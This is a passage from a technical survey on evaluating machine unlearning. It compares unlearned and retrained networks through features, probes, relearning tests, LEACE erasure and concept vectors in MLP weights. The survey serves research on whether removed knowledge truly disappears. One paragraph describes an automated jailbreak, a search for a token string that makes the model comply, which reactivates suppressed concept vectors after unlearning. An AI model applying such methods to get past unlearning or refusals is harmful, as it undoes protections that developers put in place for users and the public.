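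Unlearning can also disrupt structure that a retrained network keeps. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50 and plotted its activations in two dimensions. The retrained network still grouped the forgotten classes into distinct clusters, while gradient ascent, random-label training and SalUn scattered them among the other classes. This scattering looks like success by the absence standard but like damage by the retraining standard. Such plots can distort distances, but all three methods also produced networks with very low CKA similarity to both the original and the retrained network.

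Matching a retrained model can also require the model to use different features. In one experiment in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025), the retain set contains coloured digits whose colour alone determines the label. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so a model trained only on this set classifies by colour. Correct unlearning must therefore turn a network that recognises digits into one that recognises only colours.

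### Equal outputs can come apart

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves that a model can match a retrained one's outputs perfectly and still have different activations. Dolgova and colleagues show that this difference can matter because the outputs may stop matching as soon as someone trains the models further.

A one-feature example shows why doubling the features quadruples the effect of a training step on the output. Suppose that on some input the retrained network has a feature of 1 and a head weight of $w$, while the unlearned network has a feature of 2 and a head weight of $w/2$. Both output $w$. If we train only the heads for one step on this input, the gradient for each head weight is the feature times $g$, the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Because the outputs are equal, $g$ is the same for both networks. We choose the step size $\eta$ so that $\eta g=1$. The retrained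 network's weight then falls by 1, so its output falls by 1 × 1 = 1. The unlearned network's weight falls by 2, so its output falls by 2 × 2 = 4.

With more inputs, a step on example $i$ changes the prediction for example $j$ by $-\eta g_i$ times the dot product of the two examples' features. These dot products are the entries of the uncentred Gram matrix. Let $\Phi_r$ and $\Phi_u$ be the retrained and unlearned networks' features on the same inputs, with a tilde for the centred versions, and let $F^+_{r,i}$ and $F^+_{u,i}$ be their predictions on all inputs after a step on example $i$. In full, the proposition that links the disagreement to these matrices is

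$$\sum_i\frac{\lVert F^+_{r,i}-F^+_{u,i}\rVert_F^2}{\eta^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2}=\lVert\Phi_r\Phi_r^\top-\Phi_u\Phi_u^\top\rVert_F^2\;\ge\;\lVert\tilde\Phi_r\tilde\Phi_r^\top-\tilde\Phi_u\tilde\Phi_u^\top\rVert_F^2.$$

In the one-number case, the outputs differ by 3, so the left side is 9, and the middle is $(1-4)^2=9$. The right side is 0, because centring a single input gives zero. Two networks can therefore match after centring and still produce different outputs.

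If the two networks disagree after a training step, the unlearned network doesn't behave like a retrained one, but the proposition does not establish that it remembers anything. In the same case, features of 1 and 2 carry the same information, and the two outputs would move together if the unlearned network were trained with a quarter of the step size.

A difference in features can leave the head's output unchanged, but Dolgova and colleagues show that training usually exposes it. A step on one example changes the head's weights along that example's features, so the difference stays hidden only if it is at right angles to them. If the features of the training examples together span every direction, no difference can stay hidden after a step on each example.

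Lee and colleagues observed a similar separation in small language models. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a reference on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the reference's token probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, was about as slow as the reference. This relearning changed all the weights, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage came from the activations or from weights that had no visible effect on them.

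### Deleting data can create a feature

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which retraining adds a feature that the original model never had. In that case, unlearning that only removes features from the original model would not reproduce the retrained model's features.

Each input has a shortcut $s$ and a pair of numbers. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and $s=cy$ for some positive number $c$, so the sign of $s$ always matches the label. The pair comes from two random signs, $z_1$ and $z_2$. In the retain set, the label is 1 if the signs are equal and −1 if they differ, and the forget set uses the opposite rule. Both rules are exclusive-or (XOR) patterns, so neither sign predicts the label on its own, and no weighted sum of the two can capture the pattern.

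If $\varepsilon$ is the forget set's share of the data, the construction multiplies the signs by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the retain set and by $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ in the forget set. With a share of 10 per cent, the product of the two numbers is $0.1y$ in the retain set, which is 90 per cent of the data, and $-0.9y$ in the forget set. The two groups cancel out on average, since 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

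The network computes

$$f=as+\tfrac12(u\cdot\tilde z)^2-\tfrac12(v\cdot\tilde z)^2,$$

where $\tilde z$ is the scaled pair and training sets the number $a$ and the vectors $u$ and $v$. Both vectors start at $(\delta,0)$, so the two squares cancel at first. During training on all the data, the pulls on $u$ and $v$ from the two groups also cancel, so the vectors never move. Only $a$ grows, and the network relies entirely on the shortcut.

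Without the forget set, nothing cancels the retain set's pull on the vectors, so they move apart and the XOR feature appears immediately. Its variance eventually grows so much faster than the shortcut's that the ratio of the shortcut's variance to the XOR feature's tends to zero. This is true for any $0 < \varepsilon < 1/2$, so deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data can change which feature dominates.

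However, that result describes the limit of infinite training. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and both $c$ and $\delta$ equal to 1, the formulas in the proof imply that XOR overtakes the shortcut after about two trillion units of training time, where one step at a learning rate of 1 is one unit. If $c$ and $\delta$ stay fixed, this time grows at least exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. For practical purposes, it therefore matters more that a new feature appears in the construction than that it eventually dominates.

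Random-label training instead leaves the network with both the shortcut and the XOR feature. Its loss is lowest when the network gives both labels equal probability on the forget set, which the network achieves by developing just enough of the XOR feature to offset the shortcut on those inputs. The ratio of the shortcut's variance to the XOR feature's tends to $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, which is 4.5 for a forget set of 10 per cent and 49.5 for 1 per cent. Training on the retain set at the same time doesn't change this limit.

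Gradient ascent reaches the retrained network's balance of features, but if $\delta$ is small enough or $c$ large enough, it takes almost as long as retraining. Ascent starts very slowly because the gradient from an example is tiny when the network already gives the correct label a probability near 1. This comparison assumes the same learning rate for both, and a developer could choose a higher one for ascent.

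### Missing and extraneous features

To test for such differences in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues again count each group of similar principal components as one feature, an approach they take from *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023). For each feature $t$ of a reference group of networks, they find the component in the other group whose responses correlate with it most strongly. If that correlation is $\rho_t$, the penalty is

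$$d_t=\sqrt{1-\min(1,\rho_t/\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the correlation that counts as a full match. The penalty is 0 for a full match and 1 if nothing resembles the feature. The discrepancy combines the penalties, weighted by the features' average strengths $w_t$:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

For example, if the reference has two features with strengths 3 and 4, and the other group fully matches the first but lacks the second, $D$ is 4/5, or 0.8. With retrained networks as the reference, $D$ measures the features that unlearning failed to reproduce. With unlearned networks as the reference, it measures the features that retraining would not have produced. $D$ can understate the difference because it ignores whether a matched feature has the right strength, and because one good match in a single network counts for the whole group.

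The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The forget set contained one class from each of the dataset's 20 groups of related classes, or 20 per cent of the training images. Every method had 20 runs with different random seeds. The original and retrained networks each had features the other lacked, in similar amounts, so retraining without the forget set added features as well as removing them. On the forget set, none of the eight unlearning methods produced features close to those of the retrained networks. Some methods' features stayed close to the original ones, and others moved far from them without getting closer to the retrained ones.

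The researchers then froze each network's features and trained a new head to classify the 102 flower types in Flowers-102. In the table, "missing features" is $D$ on those flower images, and the other figures are percentages. Influence unlearning uses gradients to estimate how the weights would differ without the forget set, while Representation Unlearning changes the activations directly. AMUN is an adversarial method, and two of the same researchers proposed LTD earlier.

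| Network | Missing features | Flowers-102 accuracy | CIFAR-100 forget set | CIFAR-100 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29 | 0.0 | 70.8 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71 | | |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Representation Unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61 | 2.8 | 70.6 |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49 | 0.0 | 65.9 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 | 0.9 | 66.3 |
| Training on retain set only | 0.139 | 79.62 | 0.3 | 65.0 |
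| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 | 0.0 | 67.4 |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00 | 2.1 | 65.4 |
| Random-label | 0.160 | 75.46 | 0.4 | 65.1 |

Across the eight methods, the correlation between missing features and flower accuracy is about −0.89. Random-label training reduces accuracy on the forget set to almost zero, but flower accuracy is nearly 15 points lower with its features than with the retrained network's.

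The flower results are better evidence of damage than of a failure to learn new features. The original network already had nearly all the features that the retrained network uses on flowers, and it lost only 0.6 points. Influence unlearning did almost as well because it barely changed the network, which still recognised every image in the forget set. A good transfer score therefore doesn't show whether a method has forgotten anything.

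In a second test, the researchers trained new heads on the retain set and half of the forget set, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. Methods whose features differed more from the retrained network's, in either direction, tended to have accuracy further from the retrained network's. The exceptions were the original network and influence unlearning, which formed a separate cluster. Representation Unlearning came closest to retraining on the usual accuracy scores, but its features differed most on the forget set, and its accuracy in this test was among the furthest from retraining. When the researchers trained the new heads only on the retain set, every network scored zero on the forgotten classes, including the one from influence unlearning.

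### Correcting the mismatch

To test whether the features caused these differences, Dolgova and colleagues changed the features directly. They subtracted components that retraining would not have produced and added the missing ones, using values from a retrained network with the same seed. They did this in four stages and trained a new head after each. For SalUn, adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on a dataset of pet breeds. Correcting both kinds of mismatch also brought accuracy on the forgotten classes closer to the retrained network's. LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+ showed the same overall pattern.

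As a control, the researchers added random features instead, which did not produce the same improvement on flowers and pets. But each random feature was a weighted sum of activations that the unlearned network already had, so a linear head could gain no new information from it. The real corrections added information from another network, so it is less surprising that they helped. A fairer control would add features of the retrained network that the unlearned one already matched, because this would show whether the missing features in particular caused the improvement.

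### Retrained networks differ from one another

Two studies made similar observations and drew opposite conclusions. Kim and colleagues found that every method they tested on ImageNet left the network more similar to the original than to the retrained one, and took this as evidence that the methods had failed. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that unlearned networks were not necessarily closer to the retrained network than the original was, and concluded that successful unlearning doesn't have to reproduce the retrained network's activations. That conclusion depends on judging success by outputs, so it can't show that outputs are a sufficient test.

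Both comparisons also involve a difference in starting weights, which is unrelated to the forget set. An unlearned network starts from the original's weights, while a retrained one usually starts from its own random weights. Even perfect unlearning could therefore leave a network looking more like the original than like the retrained one.

The size of this effect depends on the architecture and training. Dolgova and colleagues used CKA to measure how similar each network was to one retrained network. For ViT-Tiny, other retrained networks scored well above every unlearning method. For ResNet-56, which had no pretraining, the retrained networks were much less similar to each other, and AMUN scored as high as an independent retrained network or slightly higher. Shared pretrained weights probably explain much of the similarity among the ViT-Tiny networks. With ResNet-56, a method can seem to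 have matched retraining because the retrained networks don't match one another.

A fair comparison therefore needs several retrained networks, and the similarity among them sets the highest score that an unlearning method can reasonably reach. *AI Engram* (2026) sets this ceiling using CKA between retrained networks with different seeds. It also compares original networks across seeds, so that comparing a network with itself doesn't inflate the score. All the networks should have the same architecture, training procedure and pretraining, and researchers should compare them on the same inputs, including some from the forget set. If the forgotten classes have close relatives in the retain set, the original and retrained networks may differ too little for the test to be informative. Kim and colleagues address this by also removing a whole set of related classes, chosen to resemble those in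 a later task.

A retrained reference can also make the absence standard less demanding. *Erase at the Core* (2026) measures how much information the features contain about the forgotten labels and scores this relative to a network retrained without the forgotten class, which gets zero by definition. The unlearned network's features can therefore still contain information about the class, as long as they contain no more than the retrained network's.

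Good references take a lot of computation, however. Dolgova and colleagues found that groups of 20 retrained networks resembled each other more closely than groups of 10, and groups of 30 more closely still, partly because a larger group offers more chances of a match. They used groups of 20 to limit the computation. Retraining 20 networks is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

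## Which tests can tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge?

Retraining small language models is practical, and if the facts are invented, researchers know which models have learned them. Kaleem used such models to check the tests themselves. Some had learned the facts, some had never learned them, and some had stopped giving the answers but certainly still encoded the facts. A test that can't distinguish hidden facts from facts that were never there can't show that an unlearning method removed anything.

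### Models with known contents

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city. He assigned 48 people to the forget set and 60 to the retain set, and used the other 48 as controls, whose birth cities he did not teach to any model. Each of the twelve city names is a single token, so accuracy, probes and the logit lens all concern the same prediction. Kaleem used six phrasings of each fact for training and held out others for testing.

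He used two models: GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights and 12 layers, and Qwen3-0.6B, which has 596 million weights and 28 layers. He fine-tuned each on the forget and retain people until it answered almost every question correctly. For comparison, he trained the same starting model on the retain people alone, three times with different random seeds. These comparison models gave the right city for 2 to 6 per cent of the forget questions, no better than guessing.

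He hid the facts by applying NPO with a retain term to the taught model while freezing the head and the lowest layers (9 or 11 in GPT-2, 21 or 27 in Qwen3). The frozen layers therefore still encode the cities.

### Comparing models fairly

Longer unlearning usually makes a model forget more but also damages it more. If one model has barely forgotten and another is badly damaged, a difference between them may be unrelated to hidden facts. Kaleem therefore used the earliest saved version from each run that met three conditions. It had to answer at most 15 per cent of the forget questions correctly, keep at least 80 per cent of the taught model's accuracy on the retain set, and have a perplexity on ordinary sentences at most 1.2 times the taught model's. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.)

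Each test gives every forget person a score, such as a probe's accuracy on that person. Kaleem compared these scores with those from a never-taught model using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s_i$ are the tested model's scores and $t_j$ the never-taught model's, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{48^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(\mathbf 1[s_i>t_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=t_j]\right).$$

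The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the tested model is higher than one from the never-taught model, with ties counted as half. For example, scores of 3 and 5 against scores of 1 and 4 give 0.75, because the tested model's score is higher in three of the four pairs. An AUROC of 0.5 means the test can't distinguish the models. The test distinguishes them as well when the AUROC is near 0 as when it is near 1.

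When Kaleem compared never-taught GPT-2 models with each other, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.56 on every test. On Qwen3, most tests gave a similar range, but two, including the probability of the right answer, ranged from 0.37 to 0.63.

### Which tests detect the hidden facts

Accuracy on the training phrasings gave an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.55 for the partly frozen models, but the matching conditions made such a low value almost inevitable. If each person's answer is simply right or wrong, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference in accuracy. The partly frozen GPT-2 models answered 14.6 per cent correctly and the never-taught ones 2 to 6 per cent, which puts the AUROC at about 0.55. The new phrasings are better evidence because Kaleem didn't use them to select the models. They gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58, so rephrasing the questions also failed to reveal that the facts were still there.

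The internal tests did reveal the hidden knowledge, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 1.00. A probe on a frozen layer must work as well as it did in the taught model. The last layer is a harder test because NPO was free to change it, and probes there still gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89. The logit lens results matched those of the taught model exactly up to the last frozen layer, and the answer disappeared only above it. The relearning test separated hidden from removed knowledge least well of the three, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.80.

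### Where probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the same tests to models unlearned without the artificial freezing. Few of these models met the conditions. Gradient difference failed on both GPT-2 and Qwen3, and one of three NPO runs failed on GPT-2. On Qwen3, all three NPO runs qualified only after he raised the perplexity limit from 1.2 to 1.35 times the original. RMU never reduced GPT-2's accuracy on the forget set below 99 per cent. On Qwen3, it barely qualified after he allowed more training, with 14.9 per cent accuracy and 1.195 times the original perplexity.

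He had also modified RMU to push only the activations at the last token of the prompt and at the answer. The forget and retain sentences shared most of their wording, so pushing the activations of every forget token conflicted with the term that protects the retain set.

The table gives the AUROC for each test. The probe results are for the last layer, except for NPO on GPT-2, where the range covers all probed layers.

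| Test | Partly frozen models | NPO, GPT-2 | NPO, Qwen3 | RMU, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes that, for both methods, probes find no more of the facts in the unlearned model than in a never-taught model, but the unlearned model relearns them much faster. The evidence is strong for RMU, whose probe score was exactly at the never-taught level while its relearning score was as high as those of models known to contain the facts. This is a single run, but it is enough to show that a failed probe doesn't prove removal.

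The case is weaker for NPO. On Qwen3, the probe and the relearning test had about the same AUROC. If the scores were independent, an AUROC comparing 48 people with 48 others would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 by chance, so values around 0.6 are not far from noise. Kaleem couldn't measure that noise directly because he ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model per architecture.

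Kaleem's claim about NPO depends largely on another scale, which sets the never-taught model at 0 and the taught model at 1. On this scale, NPO on Qwen3 scored at most 0.11 by probe and 0.70 to 0.84 by relearning, while RMU scored 3.2 by relearning. But the taught model already answers every question correctly, so further training can improve it only slightly, which makes it a poor upper reference. Kaleem acknowledges that the scale is unstable when the two reference models barely differ.

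The logit lens also distinguishes RMU from NPO. RMU left a partial trace of the answer in the middle layers, whereas NPO on Qwen3 made the answer less likely in those layers than it was in a model that had never learned the fact. Kaleem suggests that a model may relearn a fact quickly because its weights stay close to the taught model's, even when a probe can no longer read the fact from the activations.

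### Answers that are too unlikely

Every unlearned model assigned the forgotten city far less probability than a never-taught model did, with an AUROC of 0.10 to 0.17. In the never-taught GPT-2, the average natural log of that probability was −9.0, or a probability of about 1 in 8,000. The average log probability was −33 and −36 after NPO and as low as −46 in the partly frozen models. In Qwen3, it was 23 to 46 below the never-taught level after NPO and 8 below it after RMU.

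On GPT-2, NPO also lowered the score for the control people by about 16, so about two thirds of the drop was general damage rather than specific to the forget set. RMU hardly affected the control people.

A very low probability for the correct answer shows that a model differs from a retrained one, but not that it still knows the fact. Kaleem scores the probability of the correct city's token, so a model that recognised a forgotten person and made every city unlikely would fail the test without knowing the correct city. Comparing the correct city's probability with those of the other eleven for the same person would show whether the model still knows the fact. If the correct city were reliably the least likely of the twelve, anyone could recover the fact by picking the least likely city.

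Suppression can also pass output tests if it lowers the probability of the forgotten answers by the right amount. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine language models with up to 1.7 billion weights, in 45 combinations of model and random seed. In one check, they subtracted 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers just before softmax and left everything else intact. The model passed all their output tests in 12 cases, because the penalty happened to bring the answers' probabilities close to the retrained model's. They note that a relearning test would expose such a model immediately.

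A gap of 2.82 in their results runs in the opposite direction to Kaleem's effect, though he cites it as the same one. Their figure is a negative log-probability, so lower means more likely. Models that looked adequate on the training phrasings still made the forgotten facts about 17 times more likely in other phrasings than a model that had never learned them. Kaleem's result is closer to their finding that gradient ascent and NPO often made the answers much less likely than retraining did.

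### LEACE and a rule that fails

To check whether a test can detect removal, researchers need a case in which the information is certainly gone. *LEACE* (2023) provides one for information that a linear probe can read. It starts from a theorem that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activations.

One half of the proof is short. Let $X$ be the activations, $Z$ the label and $b+AX$ the probe's prediction, and let the loss $\ell$ be convex, as the usual training loss is. Averaging the predictions within each class can then only lower the loss:

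$$\mathbb E[\ell(b+AX,Z)]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[\ell(b+A\,\mathbb E[X\mid Z],Z)].$$

If every class has the same average, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so the probe can't do better.

LEACE makes the averages equal with a single formula:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average activation. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps only the directions along which the class averages then differ, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original activations removes the differences between class averages. This changes the activations as little as any linear edit can while removing those differences, measured by mean squared change. With 18 parts of speech as the classes, LEACE deleted 17 directions in the language model BERT, while an older method deleted 360 and still left some of the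 information readable.

Linear erasure can leave a concept readable by a nonlinear probe, as the small three-class network shows. Suppose the three classes are equally common and we use LEACE to remove information about whether an input belongs to class A. The features of A, B and C are (0, 2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0). LEACE sets the second feature to its average, 2/3, on every input. A then lies halfway between B and C, as it does after Edit 2, and no linear probe can separate it from them. But A is still the only class whose first feature lies between −1 and 1, so a simple nonlinear rule identifies it every time. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) therefore follows LEACE with repeated edits against nonlinear probes, training new probes along the way because each round of edits can leave information that another probe can detect.

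*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Scores of −1, −1 and 2 have the same average as three scores of 0, but their AUROC against those zeros is 1/3.

Kaleem applied LEACE to the taught models' activations for the forget people. Probe accuracy fell to 0 at every layer, below the roughly 8 per cent expected from guessing. This is probably because LEACE gave every city the same average activation, calculated over all 48 people. If a city's people in the probe's training set lie to one side of that average, those held out for testing must lie to the other, so the probe learns the wrong direction. The low score therefore doesn't undermine the erasure, but the erasure removes only linear information from these activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

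He used this case to test a rule from an earlier, unpublished version of his study. Under that rule, a change counted as specific to forgetting only if the forget activations had moved at least 1.5 times as far as the control activations, relative to their length. The table gives these ratios.

| Case | GPT-2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE: linear information erased | 1.08–1.40 | 1.45 at layers 14 and 19, 1.56–1.83 from layer 21 up |
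| Never-taught model | 1.02–1.26 | |
| Lowest 27 layers frozen: facts hidden | | 1.60 at the last layer |
| NPO | 1.04–1.33 | 1.04–1.24 |
| RMU | | 2.9–3.4 |

On GPT-2, the rule rejects LEACE, the known erasure, at every layer. It also rejects the model that never learned the facts. On Qwen3, it accepts a model known to be hiding them. LEACE probably fails the test because it applies the same formula to every activation. The control people's activations also vary along the deleted directions, so they move almost as far as the forget people's.

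### How far the calibration extends

Kaleem's study is a single-author preprint that used small models, one-word facts and 48 people to be forgotten per model. His partly frozen models represent only one way of hiding knowledge, which leaves a large part of the network untouched. A test that detects facts in these models may miss facts that another method has re-encoded or spread across many layers.

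The measurements are also easy to get wrong. In an earlier version, Kaleem padded short prompts on the left, which shifted the words' positions in GPT-2's input. As a result, the taught model appeared to have learned only about a third of the facts, when it had learned all of them.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, had already run a similar check on tests that use only a model's outputs. They trained 30 language models on facts from TOFU in varied formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. Twelve measures distinguished the two groups with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95. This shows that the measures can detect knowledge, but the models had not gone through unlearning, so it doesn't show whether the measures can detect hidden knowledge. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this check to models that accept both images and text.

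Dorna and colleagues also compared how quickly unlearned models and a retrained one recovered the facts. On their scale, 1 means the unlearned models recovered no faster than the retrained one. The score was 0.48 when they counted words shared with the correct answer, but 0.98 when they used the probability of a reworded answer. The scoring method can therefore affect whether relearning seems to expose hidden knowledge. Probes didn't help in their setup because all the probe scores were low and showed no clear trend.

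Relearning tests also need to rule out gains that come from the format of the training text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure contributes more to recovery than a shared topic does. Kaleem's control people guard against this. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) uses another control, a model that first learned a wrong answer to the same question. This model had no advantage in learning the right answer, so practice with the question didn't explain why models were faster to relearn facts they had once known. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a speech model relearned its lost first language in 12.8 per cent fewer steps than a model with a different first language needed to learn it.

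### Relearning a class without any images

Researchers can also test image classifiers by trying to restore a forgotten class without showing the network anything about it. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) freeze everything below the head and feed the head random numbers in place of activations. They keep the examples the head classifies most confidently and label the least confident ones as the forgotten class. They then train the head on both groups and test it on real images. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the forgotten class after this training, for ResNet-18 networks that had each unlearned one class. The Bad Teacher method trains a network to imitate an untrained one on the forget set.

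| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 32.7 | 46.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 23.1 | 69.3 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 |
| Random-label | 71.6 | 81.9 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 |

Even the retrained network "relearns" a class it has never seen, with up to 80 per cent accuracy for one CIFAR-100 class, so it is again the baseline. Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery of the forgotten class and preservation of the others into one score, then subtract the retrained network's score for the same class. But they report only the largest difference across classes in their main table, which makes the methods look worse. For example, continuing to train on the retain set gives a largest difference of +0.18 on CIFAR-10, although its average recovery of 32.0 per cent is slightly below the retrained network's.

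On CIFAR-10, the relearning averages agree with Gao and colleagues' linear probes. On both tests, random-label training and SalUn score well above the retrained network, while NegGrad+ and SCRUB score below it or about level with it. On CIFAR-100, all four methods score below the retrained network on the probes, but all except SalUn score above it on relearning. The two studies used separately unlearned networks, so different training settings may explain some of this disagreement. Dehghani and colleagues kept the lower layers frozen, so the disagreement can't come from differences in those layers' capacity to relearn, as it might in Kaleem's language models.

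## Do the weights keep a concept that the activations no longer show?

After RMU, Kaleem's model relearned the forgotten cities quickly even though probes found no trace of them, so something in its weights must have helped. Researchers look for such remnants by reading the weights directly or by training the edited model a little further and checking what it relearns.

### Concept vectors

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, read concepts from the feed-forward layers of language models, also known as MLP layers. From its input, such a layer computes a list of activations $m_1, m_2, \dots$ and uses them to add up fixed vectors of weights $v_1, v_2, \dots$:

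$$o=\sum_j m_j v_j.$$

The layer adds its output $o$ to the running list of numbers that eventually reaches the head. Each $v_j$ has the same length as that list, so multiplying it by the head's weights gives a score for every token, much as the logit lens does for activations. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, one of these vectors gives high scores to "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". Whenever that vector's $m_j$ is large, the layer makes words about Harry Potter more likely.

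LLaMA-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each have 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30 per cent of them with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of the rest expressed one concept, and chose among the best by hand. To test each chosen vector, they added random noise to it and left all other weights unchanged. They kept the vector only if the model's answers changed substantially on questions about its concept but stayed similar on questions about five other concepts. This left 285 concept vectors, 105 in LLaMA and 180 in OLMo.

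They then applied existing unlearning methods to each concept and measured how its vector changed. The table gives results for LLaMA. Token overlap compares the vector's highest-scoring tokens before and after unlearning, and is 1 if they stay the same. The last two columns show how much wording the model's answers share with its original ones, where 1 means identical. MEMIT rewrites a few chosen feed-forward layers, and Needle adds noise to the concept vector itself.

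| Method | Token overlap | Cosine similarity | Distance moved | Answers on the concept | Answers on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU, strengthened | 0.722 | 0.921 | 0.368 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
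| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.266 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.194 | 6.533 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

The first four methods barely changed the vectors. Judging from Needle's figures, a typical vector has a length of about 1.3, so gradient ascent moved it by roughly 0.3 per cent of its length. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

The table is weaker evidence for suppression than it looks, because the same methods changed the answers about other concepts almost as much. Much of their effect was therefore general damage, so there is little reason to expect one concept's vector to change. Small changes spread over many weights can also add up to a change in the answers. Needle changed the answers about the concept only partly, so other weights must contribute to them. Hong and colleagues accept this and add that they did not search the attention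 layers. They treat a change in the concept vector as necessary for thorough unlearning, but not as proof of it.

Unlearning did reduce how strongly the model activated these vectors. On questions about ten of the concepts, the average $m_j$ was 2.50 in the original LLaMA, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another. An automated jailbreak, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, raised these values to 4.02, 3.51 and 2.92, so the gap between the original and the DPO model stayed at about 1.1. Hong and colleagues infer that jailbreaks bypass unlearning by reactivating the vectors, but this jailbreak increased activation in all three models and did not specifically reverse the unlearning.

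### Networks trained on logical clauses

A vector that Hong and colleagues did not find could still encode the concept. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two-layer networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network receives a list of true-or-false variables and has to answer yes if at least one of several clauses holds. A clause holds if all its variables are true. For example, 16 variables may form four clauses of four variables each. After training, some first-layer units have large positive weights on the variables of one clause, so the clause is visible in the weights. Other units suppress incorrect yes answers.

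Kodama and colleagues used three methods to make the networks unlearn a clause. The first was gradient ascent. The second, the task-vector method, fine-tunes a copy of the network to strengthen the clause, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original weights. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original network on data without the clause. The researchers tuned each method so that the network no longer recognised the target clause but still recognised the others.

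They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 steps and recorded when each one recognised the target clause 80 per cent of the time. The table gives median results for clauses that share no variables. Weight distance is one minus the cosine between the old and new weights of the units that detect clauses.

| Method | Weight distance | Steps, trained on the target clause | Steps, trained only on other clauses | Runs without recovery, other clauses only |
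|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | none recovered | 100% |

After gradient ascent, the unlearned clause came back in nearly half the runs, although the fine-tuning data contained only other clauses. When clauses shared variables, it came back in 83 per cent of the gradient-ascent runs and in all the task-vector runs.

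The distilled networks serve as a control because they never trained on the target clause, and fine-tuning them on other clauses almost never taught them to detect it. The measure counts only correct yes answers, so a network could score higher by answering yes more often to everything. If fine-tuning generally had that effect, the distilled networks should have shown it too. Their weight distance of about 1 is less informative. A network trained from new random weights would probably be that far from the original even if it had learned the same clause, because different units would detect it.

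Kodama and colleagues also tested whether recovery reverses the original edit. For each unit and clause, they compared the weight change during fine-tuning with the change during unlearning. When the task-vector method had been used for unlearning, on average between 91 and 100 per cent of the fine-tuning change lay along the same line as the unlearning change. They take this as evidence of a directed return to the old weights.

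A simpler explanation is that the variables in a clause play the same role, so almost any training raises or lowers their weights together. The two changes would then lie along the same line even if they were unrelated. The measure also ignores sign, so a change that deepened the unlearning would score just as high. It was also high for clauses that nobody had tried to remove. The return of the clause without examples is better evidence of residue than the direction of the weight changes.

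### Facts that return without being shown

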